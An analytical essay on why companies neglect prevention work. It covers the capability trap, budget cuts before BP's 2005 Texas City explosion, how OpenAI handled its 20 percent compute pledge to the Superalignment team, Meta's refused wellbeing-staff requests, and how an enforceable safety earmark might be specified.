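Repenning and Sterman (2001) used more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to study why companies neglect maintenance, training and other work that would save them trouble later. Their title, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, comes from an engineer at a car company.

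Their explanation depends on the delay between skipping maintenance and seeing the damage. A factory manager who is behind schedule can raise output at once by skipping maintenance and running the machines for longer. The machines take months or years to wear out, but then they break down more often, the factory falls further behind, and the manager has even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. Doing the maintenance lowers output while the machines are switched off and improves it only later.

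Managers can also misread the early gains. In one of the paper's examples, a manager demands six more hours of productive work a week from each employee. The employees find two hours by taking shorter breaks and four by dropping training and improvement work. The manager sees only the extra output and credits all six hours to the pressure, which overstates its effect threefold.

Feedback is even weaker for rare disasters. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 percent with a safety programme and 2 percent without it. A company that keeps the programme has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster, compared with about 82 percent for a company that cancels it. Cancelling doubles the yearly risk, but most companies that cancelled would spend less and still go ten years without a disaster.

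The case studies also include companies that escaped this pattern. At the chemical company Du Pont, a team built a simulation game that let staff play through several years of neglected maintenance in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 percent at the plants that took up the programme by the end of 1993, and rose by 7 percent at 23 comparable plants that did not. The plants weren't assigned at random, so better managers may explain part of the difference. Companywide cost-cutting then took people away from the programme and limited its growth. A team member complained that as soon as problems went down, the company would move people off the work and the problems would come back.

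A refinery that BP owned in Lima, Ohio, used the same game. Its maintenance costs rose by 30 percent in the first six months, but managers had seen this happen in the game and carried on. By the refinery's own figures, pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team at Lima also stopped a waste of butane that had been costing $1.5 million a year. The repair took two weeks and cost $5,000. Members of the team had known how to do it for eight years and could see the benefit, but they had believed there was no time or money for that sort of work. This is a somewhat different problem from success going unnoticed.

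### The cuts before the Texas City explosion

Another BP refinery, in Texas City, Texas, is a good case for testing the idea that companies cut prevention because its success is invisible, since federal investigators obtained the company's internal audits and emails. On 23 March 2005, workers starting up a unit there overfilled a tower. Flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off, and the resulting vapor cloud exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) puts the financial losses at more than $1.5 billion.

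BP had acquired the refinery in 1999 and soon ordered its refineries to cut fixed spending by 25 percent. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigation of BP Texas City Refinery Disaster Continues* (2006) describes some of the consequences. The central training staff shrank from 30 people in 1997 to eight in 2004. Four safety coordinator posts, covering the unit that exploded and others nearby, stood empty. In 2002 the refinery considered replacing the old vent system with a flare but decided against it to save money. The board concluded that a flare would have prevented the accident or made it much less severe.

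The timing fits Repenning and Sterman's account well, because the savings came immediately while the equipment decayed over years. The refinery had nine managers between 1997 and the investigation. Merritt (2007), the board's chairman, told Congress in *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* that managers were rewarded for meeting cost targets and would be gone before the consequences arrived.

But the decay was visible, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) lists warnings from every year between 2002 and 2005. A 2002 internal report tied the refinery's problems to a decade of lower maintenance spending, and executives in London received such findings. BP executives still challenged their refineries in 2004 to cut another 25 percent. A safety plan for 2005 listed as a key risk that the refinery "kills someone in the next 12-18 months". The refinery's staff saw a presentation of that plan eight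 days before the explosion. By 2004, BP's managers realised what their cuts were doing, unlike the managers Repenning and Sterman describe.

BP's choice of safety measures explains more of this. According to Merritt, safety had a weight of only 10 percent in managers' pay plans, and the plans measured it solely by the rate of recordable injuries. Most of those injuries come from falls, slips and vehicle accidents, and the rate doesn't include deaths. In 2004 Texas City had the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the industry average, but it also had three major accidents that killed three people. Bonuses at the site went up. Spending on the refinery had grown since 2000, but most of the increase went to environmental projects and emergency repairs. This is close to what one would expect from Holmström and Milgrom. BP rewarded one measurable kind of safety, and managers improved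 it while protection against more dangerous accidents got worse.

The safety specialists' lack of power probably played a part too. After the merger, BP split up the central group responsible for preventing fires and explosions, and its specialists no longer reported to the refinery's senior leaders. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes an independent panel that reviewed BP's refineries and found "a number of weak process safety voices" with little influence on strategy.

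A low s is harder to blame. BP presumably bore much of the $1.5 billion itself, although no such figure includes the losses of the families of the dead. But before the accident, the law charged BP very little for running the risk. Over the previous twenty years, ten workers died at the site, and the federal workplace safety regulator collected $77,860 in fines from the refinery. Executives who paid attention to what BP was actually charged would have seen almost nothing before the accident.

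BP disputed the board's account. EHS Today's *CSB* reports that a BP spokesman pointed to the company's own investigation, which did not name funding and budget decisions among the root causes. Another spokesman had told the Oil & Gas Journal in *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast* that BP agreed the accident was preventable but did not understand the basis for some of the board's comments. The board has the stronger case, because it interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and some of the most damaging statements come from BP's own audits. However, it worked backwards from a disaster, so it cannot say how many refineries made similar cuts without an explosion.

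The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP's executives had cut spending without assessing the effect on safety, and it recommended that regulators require such an assessment for budget cuts that might affect safety. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, which the board published in March 2025, reports that 25 of the investigation's 26 recommendations had been closed, leaving only the one on budget cuts open.

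### Whether safety is the reason

All of this might be irrelevant if leaders refuse every kind of long-term, uncertain work. OpenAI's leaders reportedly rejected Jerry Tworek's requests to study models that keep learning, which suggests that they might. This was capability research that could be worth a great deal if it worked. When he left after seven years, he said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". If a senior researcher with a record of success could not get chips for capability research, the rejection of a safety team's request doesn't show that anyone was hostile to safety.

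Mark Chen disputed the wider picture, saying that foundational research gets most of the company's compute and that OpenAI had hundreds of bottom-up projects on long-term questions beyond any single product. He and Tworek's friends could both be right, since a company can run hundreds of small projects and still refuse one large one. If OpenAI refused Tworek because Pachocki had more faith in its existing approach, it was picking winners in the way Stein described, and Tworek lost on the scientific merits as Pachocki saw them.

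The projects OpenAI turned down, including Tworek's, may also be better described as far from the main language model and the effort to improve ChatGPT than as "long-term." The American Bazaar reports that when Sam Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, he shelved work on advertising, shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse in a memo. Advertising is a short-term, commercial project, and the image and video teams that felt neglected already had products. A former senior employee told the Financial Times that people outside the "main bets" felt like second-class citizens.

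The same article describes one departure closer to safety, that of Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave. Two people familiar with her exit said that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The article doesn't say that she asked for chips or people and was refused, and she did not comment. Such a refusal would be hard to explain by saying that the work was far from the product or slow to show results, because it was urgent and concerned the company's main product.

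A company could tell these explanations apart by sorting its log of requests by purpose and by how soon results were due. The approval rates below are invented to show the pattern each explanation would produce on its own.

| Type of request | If leaders avoid long-term work | If leaders undervalue safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product work, results in weeks | 80% | 80% |
| Safety tests, results in weeks | 80% | 40% |
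| Capability research, results in years | 30% | 80% |
| Safety research, results in years | 30% | 40% |

The best-known refusals, of requests from OpenAI's Superalignment team, belong in the bottom row, where both explanations give low numbers, so they don't help much in deciding which is right. Tworek's request belongs in the row above and counts somewhat in favour of the long-term explanation, but it is one case. The second row is the most useful because requests like the hospital-network tests are cheap, quick and tied to the company's next product. If executives refused them much more often than product requests of the same size, impatience would not explain it.

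A real log would probably show a mixture of causes, and readers would have to compare requests of similar size, quality and closeness to the main model. Changes over time would help separate the causes. If approvals of safety work rose after a new liability law made developers pay for more of the harm, that would suggest a low s had been holding approvals down. If they rose only after the company tied managers' bonuses to safety results, measurement would be the more likely cause. Emails from the week of each decision would be better evidence, since they might record the reasons.

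The log would also need to include requests that people wanted to make and didn't. Google researchers who shape their proposals to suit Gemini would appear in it as successes, even if they had hoped to study something else. Three BP safety engineers described something similar after accidents at the company's refinery in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes them as saying that cost pressures discouraged staff from asking the right questions until "eventually staff stopped asking". An investigator at an AI company would have to interview the safety team about projects it never proposed.

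## What a pledged share of compute delivered at OpenAI

Most safety teams have to get compute approved one request at a time, but in July 2023 OpenAI publicly pledged a fifth of its compute to the problem its Superalignment team was created to solve. OpenAI closed the team ten months later, and people who had worked with it said it had never received anything close to that amount. Much of the argument since then has been about what "a fifth" meant.

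### The July 2023 promise

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, wrote the announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wanted to find out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on vast amounts of compute to do the rest of the work. Most of the compute would therefore be used late in the project, after the automated researcher had been built.

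OpenAI's announcement stated the promise twice, in different words. The opening paragraph said that OpenAI was starting a new team and dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". A later passage dedicated the same 20 percent, over the next four years, to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The announcement called the team the company's main research bet on the problem, but said many other teams were expected to contribute. Someone who read only the opening would probably conclude that the compute was for the new team, but under the later wording other teams could use some of it.

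Sutskever and Leike wrote that the new team's work was in addition to OpenAI's existing efforts to make models like ChatGPT safer and to deal with risks such as misuse and disinformation.

News outlets disagreed from the start about the size of the promise. The Decoder described it as 20 percent of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post described it as a share of the compute power that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had yet to buy. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), but he did not specify 20 percent of what. The Decoder's reading fits the announcement best, because the announcement's phrase "to date" fixes the amount as of July 2023. But "secured" might mean only chips that were already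 running, or it might include chips under contract for later delivery.

OpenAI benefited from the promise before it had assigned any chips. The announcement was also a job advertisement. Years later Leike told The New Yorker that "it was a pretty effective retention tool", in a passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*.

### Ordinary budgets and refused requests

OpenAI seems to have had no separate procedure for delivering the pledged compute. Kahn's sources said the team got its compute through the same quarterly budget as everyone else, received far less than the pledged fifth, and routinely had its requests for flex compute refused by executives. Bob McGrew reportedly delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati reportedly helped decide on them. Neither responded to Kahn's questions.

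The team was still far below 20 percent when OpenAI refused these requests, so it wasn't asking for more than the promised share. OODA Loop relays a similar account from a member of the team, who said OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute. This person may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports may not be independent.

None of these accounts gives the size of a request or the reason for a refusal. Refusing 500 chips for a well-planned experiment in a quiet month would look bad, but executives could more easily defend refusing 20,000 chips in the week of a major launch, even despite the promise.

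One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how to calculate what it was owed. It might have been 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and nearly everything in the fourth. Without a schedule, the team could not show that any particular refusal broke the promise. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, McGrew could turn down every flex request in the first year without breaking the promise.

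The team did get some research done. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. But the same source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### The loss of Sutskever

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the firing and told Altman about it. OpenAI's employees rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the firing, and Altman returned as chief executive in less than a week. Sutskever lost his board seat. According to Kahn's sources, he never came back to work, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. The sources denied reports that he was still leading the team remotely.

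The sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments about its compute. Leike still led the team, but it had lost Sutskever's backing. This account fits Pfeffer and Salancik's finding that powerful university departments got more money than their workload explained.

However, only five of the sources said that the shortage got worse after the board crisis, while one traced it to the team's beginning. Both accounts could be true if an early shortage got worse. But if the team was already badly short of chips in its first four months, then even Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, could not get OpenAI to deliver what it had promised. His absence might then explain why the shortage got worse, but not why it began.

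The sources had little to compare. If OpenAI budgeted by calendar quarter, it would have set only one budget between the July announcement and the November crisis, the one for October to December. The team's allocations for that quarter and the next two would probably settle the disagreement, but they don't appear to be public.

### The closure of the team

Leike resigned within days after Sutskever announced he was leaving. On 17 May 2024, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). The shortage of compute was one of his several complaints.

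OpenAI then told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. They could go on doing alignment research elsewhere, but there was no longer a team whose leader could ask for the promised compute at the next budget round. Altman and Brockman thanked Leike publicly and set out their plans for safety. By Kahn's account, the plans emphasized testing models under development much more than theoretical ways to make future, more powerful models safe.

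OpenAI also lost many of the people who could have used the compute. In August 2024 a former researcher said that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as a person) had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Courthouse News reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in Elon Musk's case against the company that she left at the end of 2024, after it had disbanded two safety teams. Her testimony is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts because she gave it under oath, but it is about the teams rather than their compute.

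### OpenAI's reply to the senators

Five US senators wrote to Altman on 22 July 2024 with twelve questions. They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if so, what steps it was taking. They asked for the actual percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI could say yes without giving the number.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20 percent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to cover safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman made the same point the next day in a post that NDTV reproduced. This wording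 differed considerably from that of the pledge a year earlier.

| Statement | Share of what | Over what period | For what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Announcement, opening paragraph (July 2023) | Compute secured to date | Not stated | "This effort", just after the new team |
| Announcement, later paragraph (July 2023) | Compute secured to date | Four years | Superintelligence alignment |
| Kwon's letter (July 2024) | Compute OpenAI "had secured" | Several years | Safety work across the company |
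| Altman's post (August 2024) | "The computing resources" | Not stated | Safety work across the company |

Kwon was partly right. Sutskever and Leike expected many teams to contribute, so OpenAI could have kept the promise as written without giving the whole 20 percent to one team. But they promised the compute for superintelligence alignment and described work on the safety of current models as separate. By Kwon's account, a system that stops ChatGPT from giving instructions for a bomb could count towards the promise, an interpretation that is hard to find in the original text.

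OpenAI could have made this point in May 2024, when Kahn asked for comment on a story saying it had broken the promise, but it did not respond. Its silence is only weak evidence, since companies ignore reporters for many reasons.

### The reported 1 to 2 percent

The most specific estimate of what the team received came almost two years after it closed, in The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In the passage that thezvi quotes, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that its resources came to "between one and two per cent of the company's compute". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarises the memos at the center of the investigation, which OpenAI staff, including Sutskever, had compiled.

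Four people who were close enough to the team to know agreed on a range, which is better evidence than one person's guess. But they are anonymous, and some of them may be the same people who spoke to Kahn. The passage is also unclear about whether they meant the compute OpenAI had at the time or the compute it had secured by July 2023, and whether the range covers the team's whole existence. These uncertainties can't explain the gap between 2 percent and 20 percent, but they do affect whether the team was behind some of the more modest schedules.

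A researcher on the team told the magazine that most of the team's compute was on the company's oldest cluster, "with the worst chips". The team's share of OpenAI's processing power may have been smaller than its share of the chips. If an old chip does a third as many operations per second as a new one, 900 old chips do as much work as 300 new ones. Researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money. The magazine says OpenAI disputes this, but only after the claim about better hardware, so it isn't clear that OpenAI also disputes the 1 to 2 percent figure.

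The New Yorker also reports that Leike complained to Murati and she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said this, it is hard to reconcile with Kwon's assurance in 2024 that OpenAI was keeping the commitment. Perhaps Murati thought the promise was a fifth of all the company's compute for one team, while Kwon was defending something much smaller. Or perhaps OpenAI made a promise that at least one of its top executives never expected it to keep. thezvi takes the harsher view and objects most to a company volunteering a promise, letting people act on it, and later telling them it was never realistic.

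### What a fifth can mean when capacity doubles

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing capacity when it pledges 20 percent to safety, and its capacity doubles every year. It could reserve 20 units for safety for four years. It could instead spread one year's use of 20 units over four years, giving safety 5 units a year. Or it could give safety 20 percent of its total capacity each year.

| Year | Total capacity | Keep 20 units | Use 5 units a year | True 20 percent share |
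| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 |
| 2 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 5 (2.5%) | 40 |
| 3 | 400 | 20 (5%) | 5 (1.25%) | 80 |
| 4 | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 5 (about 0.6%) | 160 |
| Four years together | 1,500 | 80 (5.3%) | 20 (1.3%) | 300 |

The true share is fifteen times the spread-out amount, yet a company could describe either as "20 percent of our compute over four years". The words "secured to date" rule out the true share but leave unclear whether OpenAI promised to keep 20 units or to use 5 a year.

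The company could also leave most of the four-year total until the last year, as one of Kahn's sources feared. If it provided 1 unit a year for three years, it would owe 17 units in the fourth. By then 17 units would be only about 2 percent of its capacity, so waiting would make the promise much easier to keep. But the team would have almost no compute for the first three years, and OpenAI's team lasted less than a year.

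OpenAI's actual capacity grew faster than this, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 percent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the promise was for one year's use of that fifth, OpenAI could have delivered it in about eight days using all its capacity at the end of 2025. It would probably have taken less time, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The pledge might have been a fifth of a larger amount if "secured" included chips on order in July 2023, but OpenAI hasn't published that number.

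If OpenAI had promised to keep a fifth of its July 2023 capacity for the team, the reported 1 to 2 percent falls far short. It probably also falls short of 5 units a year. In the first year of the example, 2 percent is 2 units. If capacity had grown to two and a half times its starting level by the time the team closed, 2 percent, the top of the reported range, would have come to 5 units, but only at the very end. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, the team was not behind.

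Kahn's sources and The New Yorker's together make a strong case that the Superalignment team didn't get a fifth of OpenAI's compute under any ordinary reading of the pledge. They can't show that OpenAI broke the promise in its later paragraph, because other teams' work on superintelligence alignment could count toward it and the four years don't end until July 2027.

### What an enforceable earmark has to specify

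An earmark reserves a share or amount of a resource in advance for one purpose. The Superalignment team's experience suggests what an earmark's terms need to cover so that the intended recipients can rely on it.

A pledged percentage could apply to all of a company's compute or only its research compute. If OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers, 20 percent of the research half would be about 10 percent of the total. The pledge also has to specify whether the share grows with the company, whether chips on order count, and whether the company measures chips or the operations they can perform. If it leaves these terms open, a team could receive its full share in chips that nobody else wants.

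If a pledge of compute has no fixed period, the company can always say that the compute is coming later. A quarterly minimum would suit a company that sets quarterly budgets, because a shortfall would show within three months. An annual minimum gives the team more freedom to run one large experiment, but a team that has received nothing by September may have trouble using a year's compute by December.

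The company also has to define what counts as safety work. Monitoring customers' use of a model broadly qualifies. OpenAI reports a monitoring overhead of about a fifth. At that rate, monitoring a workload of 100 units would use all 20 units set aside in the example and leave none for research into controlling future systems. A company could set separate minimums for monitoring and long-term research. It would also need a rule for projects that make a model both safer and more useful, since teams would have a reason to relabel them as safety work.

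OpenAI's promise may have been weakest on who controlled the reserved compute. The safety team had to ask for chips even when it was far below the promised amount, and executives with other priorities could say no. If the head of the safety team can assign the reserved chips without further approval, an executive who wants them for a launch has to ask the safety team, rather than the other way around.

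Finally, someone outside the safety team's chain of command has to check the numbers and report them to people who can act on a shortfall. The senators who questioned OpenAI had no figures to compare with its answer. Kwon's letter mentioned a new safety and security committee reviewing OpenAI's processes, and such a committee could have checked the allocation every quarter.

A usable earmark might therefore give the alignment team at least 5 percent of the operations that the company's research chips can perform each quarter, on hardware of average quality or better. The team's leader would choose projects from an agreed list of alignment work. Within 30 days of the quarter's end, an internal auditor would report to the board on how much the team had received, and the company would add any shortfall to the next quarter's minimum. The percentage is much smaller than the one OpenAI announced,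 but the team would know within four months of the quarter's start whether it had received its full share.

### Reserving chips that a team cannot yet use

The best argument for an earmark is that executives decide once, before they know which launch will be late, instead of weighing safety against projects with quicker returns at every budget round. An earmark can also remain in place after its sponsor leaves, and it lets researchers plan experiments that take several quarters.

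In 2024 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a minimum for the whole industry: a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, so a third of that part of its budget would have been about $2.7 billion. The amount would grow with the budget instead of depending on how much compute a company had secured on a particular day, which was one weakness of OpenAI's promise. But "safety and ethical use" is so broad that a company could spend its third on filters and monitoring for current products and still leave a team like Superalignment short of compute.

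Guaranteeing a safety team a minimum share of compute can leave chips idle. At the price Google agreed to pay SpaceX, leaving 1,000 chips unused for a quarter would waste about $25 million. A team that expects to lose whatever it doesn't use also has a reason to run experiments of little value. The minimum can also become a maximum if executives answer every later request by pointing out that safety already has its 5 percent.

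OpenAI's team might not have been able to use all of its promised compute at once. The New Yorker put the potential value of that compute at more than a billion dollars, which is at least $10 million per person per year when spread over four years and about 25 people. A team of that size would probably have needed time to hire engineers and design experiments large enough to use it well, and the team planned to do its heaviest computing near the end. Executives therefore had a reasonable case for starting with much less than 20 percent.

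But this doesn't explain the refusals. If Kahn's sources are right, OpenAI was turning down requests from a team that had work ready and was well below its promised amount. Executives may have judged that the chips would do more good elsewhere, and outsiders can't tell whether they were right without seeing the requests. An earmark, though, is meant to stop executives from remaking that judgement every quarter.

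A company can avoid most of the waste by lending the unused chips to other teams and letting the safety team take them back at short notice. Suppose the safety team has a right to 1,000 chips, uses 400, and lends out the other 600 on a week's notice. It then learns that a model will launch in six weeks and that the hospital-network tests need 500 chips. It gets the chips back after one week and finishes the three-week test two weeks before launch. The borrowers have to use the chips for work they can easily stop and restart, such as batches of small experiments. If executives lend the chips to a large training run instead, the safety team will be asking for them back when the company least wants to return them.

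A company could also let the reserve grow with the team, starting with a guaranteed 2 percent of research compute and raising it as the team hires people and runs larger experiments, on a schedule published at the start. This promise would attract less attention than a pledge of 20 percent and might recruit fewer people on the day of the announcement. But researchers who joined would know how much compute they could request in their first quarter.

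## How safety posts are requested and filled

A safety team with guaranteed chips still needs people to write the tests and read the results. Adding people usually takes longer than adding chips, and a staffing request can stall even after executives approve it.

### From a staffing case to a working team

Suppose the hospital-network team wants three more engineers. Its leader writes a staffing case explaining what the engineers would do, why the current staff can't do it, and what could go wrong without them. If executives agree, they authorise three posts, but the leader doesn't yet have anyone to fill them.

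To fill safety posts from outside, the leader has to find good candidates, outbid other employers, and wait while the recruits work out their notice. An internal transfer avoids most of these steps, but the engineer's current manager has to agree and may want a project finished first. New arrivals then need access to the unreleased model, the chips and the company's internal records. Developers guard these closely, so a security team may have to approve each person. Finally, someone has to teach the new engineers how the existing tests work.

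The table shows how long this might take, using invented numbers.

| Step | Outside recruit | Internal transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorisation | 6 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Finding the person | 12 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Notice or handover | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Access to systems | 2 weeks | 1 week |
| Training | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Total | 36 weeks | 13 weeks |

Neither would help with a launch in six weeks. A chief executive could speed up a transfer by ordering managers to release people at once, but the new engineers would still have to learn the work, and teaching them takes time from the people who already know it. If each of the three newcomers needs a quarter of an experienced engineer's time, a team of six has the working time of only 5.25 engineers until the newcomers start to contribute. A team leader close to a launch might therefore sensibly turn down help.

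A company can also easily withdraw an authorised post while it is empty, because it doesn't have to dismiss anyone. The longer recruitment takes, the more likely a bad quarter or a hiring freeze is to come before the post is filled.

### Meta's request for wellbeing staff

The best-documented staffing request at a company that develops AI was made in 2021 at Meta, then called Facebook. The new staff would have worked on bullying, self-harm and compulsive use among young people on Instagram and Facebook, not on testing AI models. But the case shows how leaders at a big AI developer handled a request for safety staff, and the evidence includes emails from the time.

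The emails became public through lawsuits and Congress. In November 2023 the Massachusetts Attorney General (2023) quoted many of them in a complaint against Meta. Later that month, a letter published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (2023) demanded the correspondence from Meta, and the Senate Judiciary Committee released some of it before a hearing on 31 January 2024. The New York Times analysed roughly 1,400 pages of company documents that Tennessee filed in its own case.

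Meta's leaders had received similar requests before. In April 2017, according to New Mexico's complaint, Instagram's chief executive asked Mark Zuckerberg for more staff to reduce harm to users. Zuckerberg replied that he would include Instagram in a hiring plan but that Facebook had "more extreme issues". In April 2019 another executive, David Ginsberg, asked for 24 engineers, researchers and other staff to work on loneliness and compulsive use. A week later Susan Li, then a finance executive and later chief financial officer, told him the project was "not funded" because of staffing constraints. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, also decided against paying for it.

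The 2021 request started with Instagram's wellbeing team. In August its members took their case to Nick Clegg, then Meta's vice-president of global affairs, and he took it to Zuckerberg. *Blumenthal to Meta CEO*, a release from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, cites a 28 August memo in which Clegg complained of a lack of investment. Clegg asked for 45 people, including 20 engineers. He wrote that politicians in several countries were worried about young people's mental health, and warned that US states might take legal action. Meta's chief product officer, its chief operating officer and another senior product executive backed the plan, according to Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff* (2024).

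| Date | Posts requested | Engineers among them | Known replies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2019 | 24 | Some | Li: "not funded" | Refused |
| August 2021 | 45 | 20 | None from Zuckerberg | Not funded |
| November 2021 | 32 | None | Li deferred to Zuckerberg and suggested that funding was unlikely | Unknown |

In September 2021, before Clegg had an answer, The Wall Street Journal published articles based on internal documents about Instagram's effects on teenage girls. Despite the public pressure, Emily Dalton Smith, a product vice-president, wrote in October that "we got 0 new well-being funding for 2022", in an email that the Tennessee Attorney General also quotes. She added that her colleagues would have to weigh the work against other priorities, which presumably meant taking people from other projects.

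Clegg tried again in November with a smaller request, and acknowledged that the first one "was not funded". The chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote to him that she was supportive but could make "no promise" because of budget problems across the company. Massachusetts quotes Li as calling staffing too "constrained" to meet the request, but in The New York Times' account of her email, she left the decision to Zuckerberg. Meta did not answer the newspaper's question about whether it had granted the second request.

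The second version cut the total from 45 posts to 32. It dropped all 20 engineers and raised the number of other staff from 25 to 32. Dalton Smith had written that Meta's biggest gap was in getting its research into plans for its products, and engineers are the people who change products. Even if Meta granted the November request in full, the new staff would probably have needed engineers from other teams to build whatever they recommended.

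The accounts differ on whether Zuckerberg refused the August request. Claims Journal says he rejected it, while Massachusetts alleges that he ignored it for months. At the hearing, Blumenthal read from an email in which Clegg's assistant said the package "lost out to the various other pressures and priorities". These accounts would be consistent if Meta settled its 2022 plan without the posts and nobody told Clegg directly that his request had been refused. But the committee released no reply from Zuckerberg, so the emails don't show how much of the decision was his.

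At least the first of Clegg's requests at Meta failed, even though he did most of what the research on winning executives' attention recommends. He was a senior sponsor, had allies in the product teams, and tied the request to legal and political trouble that soon arrived. In Bower's study of a large manufacturer, top managers usually approved projects that reached them with that kind of backing.

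Money alone is a weak explanation for Meta's decision. Blumenthal said that Clegg had asked for "45 to 84 engineers" and that 84 would have cost about $50 million, though other accounts give the request as 45 staff, 20 of them engineers. At that rate, roughly $600,000 each and presumably for a year, 45 people would have cost about $27 million, compared with Meta's 2021 revenue of nearly $118 billion. Meta added more than 13,000 jobs that year, about 290 for every post in the August request. Li may still have been right that staffing was constrained, if other managers had already claimed the planned posts, but in that case Meta had put those managers' work ahead of Clegg's.

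Approval might not have been enough, either. If Meta had authorised the 32 posts in early December 2021 and filled them as quickly as the outside recruit in the first table, the staff would have been ready in early July 2022. That month Meta reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and Zuckerberg said that teams would shrink. Fortune (2022) reported that in September, while trying to reduce costs, Meta cut its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for ethical problems in new products. Massachusetts says that Meta also dismissed at least 16 members of Instagram's wellbeing group and ended more than 100 posts related to trust, integrity and responsibility.

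Meta disputes the states' account. In a statement to Good Morning America about the Massachusetts case, it said the complaint used "selective quotes from hand-picked documents" and the company had more than 30 tools and resources for teenagers and parents. By 2024 a spokesperson put the number at more than 50. The Hill's *Zuckerberg ‘vetoed,’ ‘ignored’ plans to boost teen well-being on Meta platforms* reports that Meta also contested the claims about its investment in wellbeing. Meta's point about selection is fair, because the lawyers suing it chose the quotations. But it could answer the question about the 32 posts with one number, and it hasn't done so publicly.

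The litigation was still going on in August 2026, when Colorado's chief trial counsel questioned Arturo Béjar, a former consultant to Instagram's wellbeing team. Béjar testified that Zuckerberg never answered his email about harm to users, including Béjar's daughter (MLex, 2026). This email was separate from Clegg's request.

### Lost teams and lost posts at OpenAI

No comparable set of emails from an AI developer's safety team has become public. Most of what is known concerns people who left and teams that closed, which doesn't directly show how many safety posts a company cut. Suppose a company closes a safety team of 12. Eight members continue the same work in other teams, two move to building products, and two resign and aren't replaced. The company has lost four safety posts. Another company might keep its safety team open but not replace eight people who leave, which would cut twice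 as many posts.

With its departures in 2024, OpenAI more closely resembled the second company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, told Goldman that of about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, about 16 were left by August. He described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. Kokotajlo had quit in April, so his count probably relied partly on friends who were still there. He was also counting people rather than posts. If OpenAI later recruited replacements, it lost about 14 experienced researchers but fewer posts than that.

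OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024. In October, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was also closing his AGI Readiness team, which studied how the company and the wider world should prepare for artificial general intelligence. According to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024), OpenAI's new chief economist took over the team's economic research, and the company was spreading the staff among other teams. The economists' posts apparently survived under a new manager, but Brundage didn't specify what the rest of the staff would do, so it is unclear whether they kept working on preparation for advanced AI.

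OpenAI's Preparedness team kept its name while its leadership and responsibilities changed. The company set it up in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in spring 2025 and became what he called an intern on a healthcare team. A spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those for evaluations and safety measures. OpenAI had also moved all safety governance to a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group.

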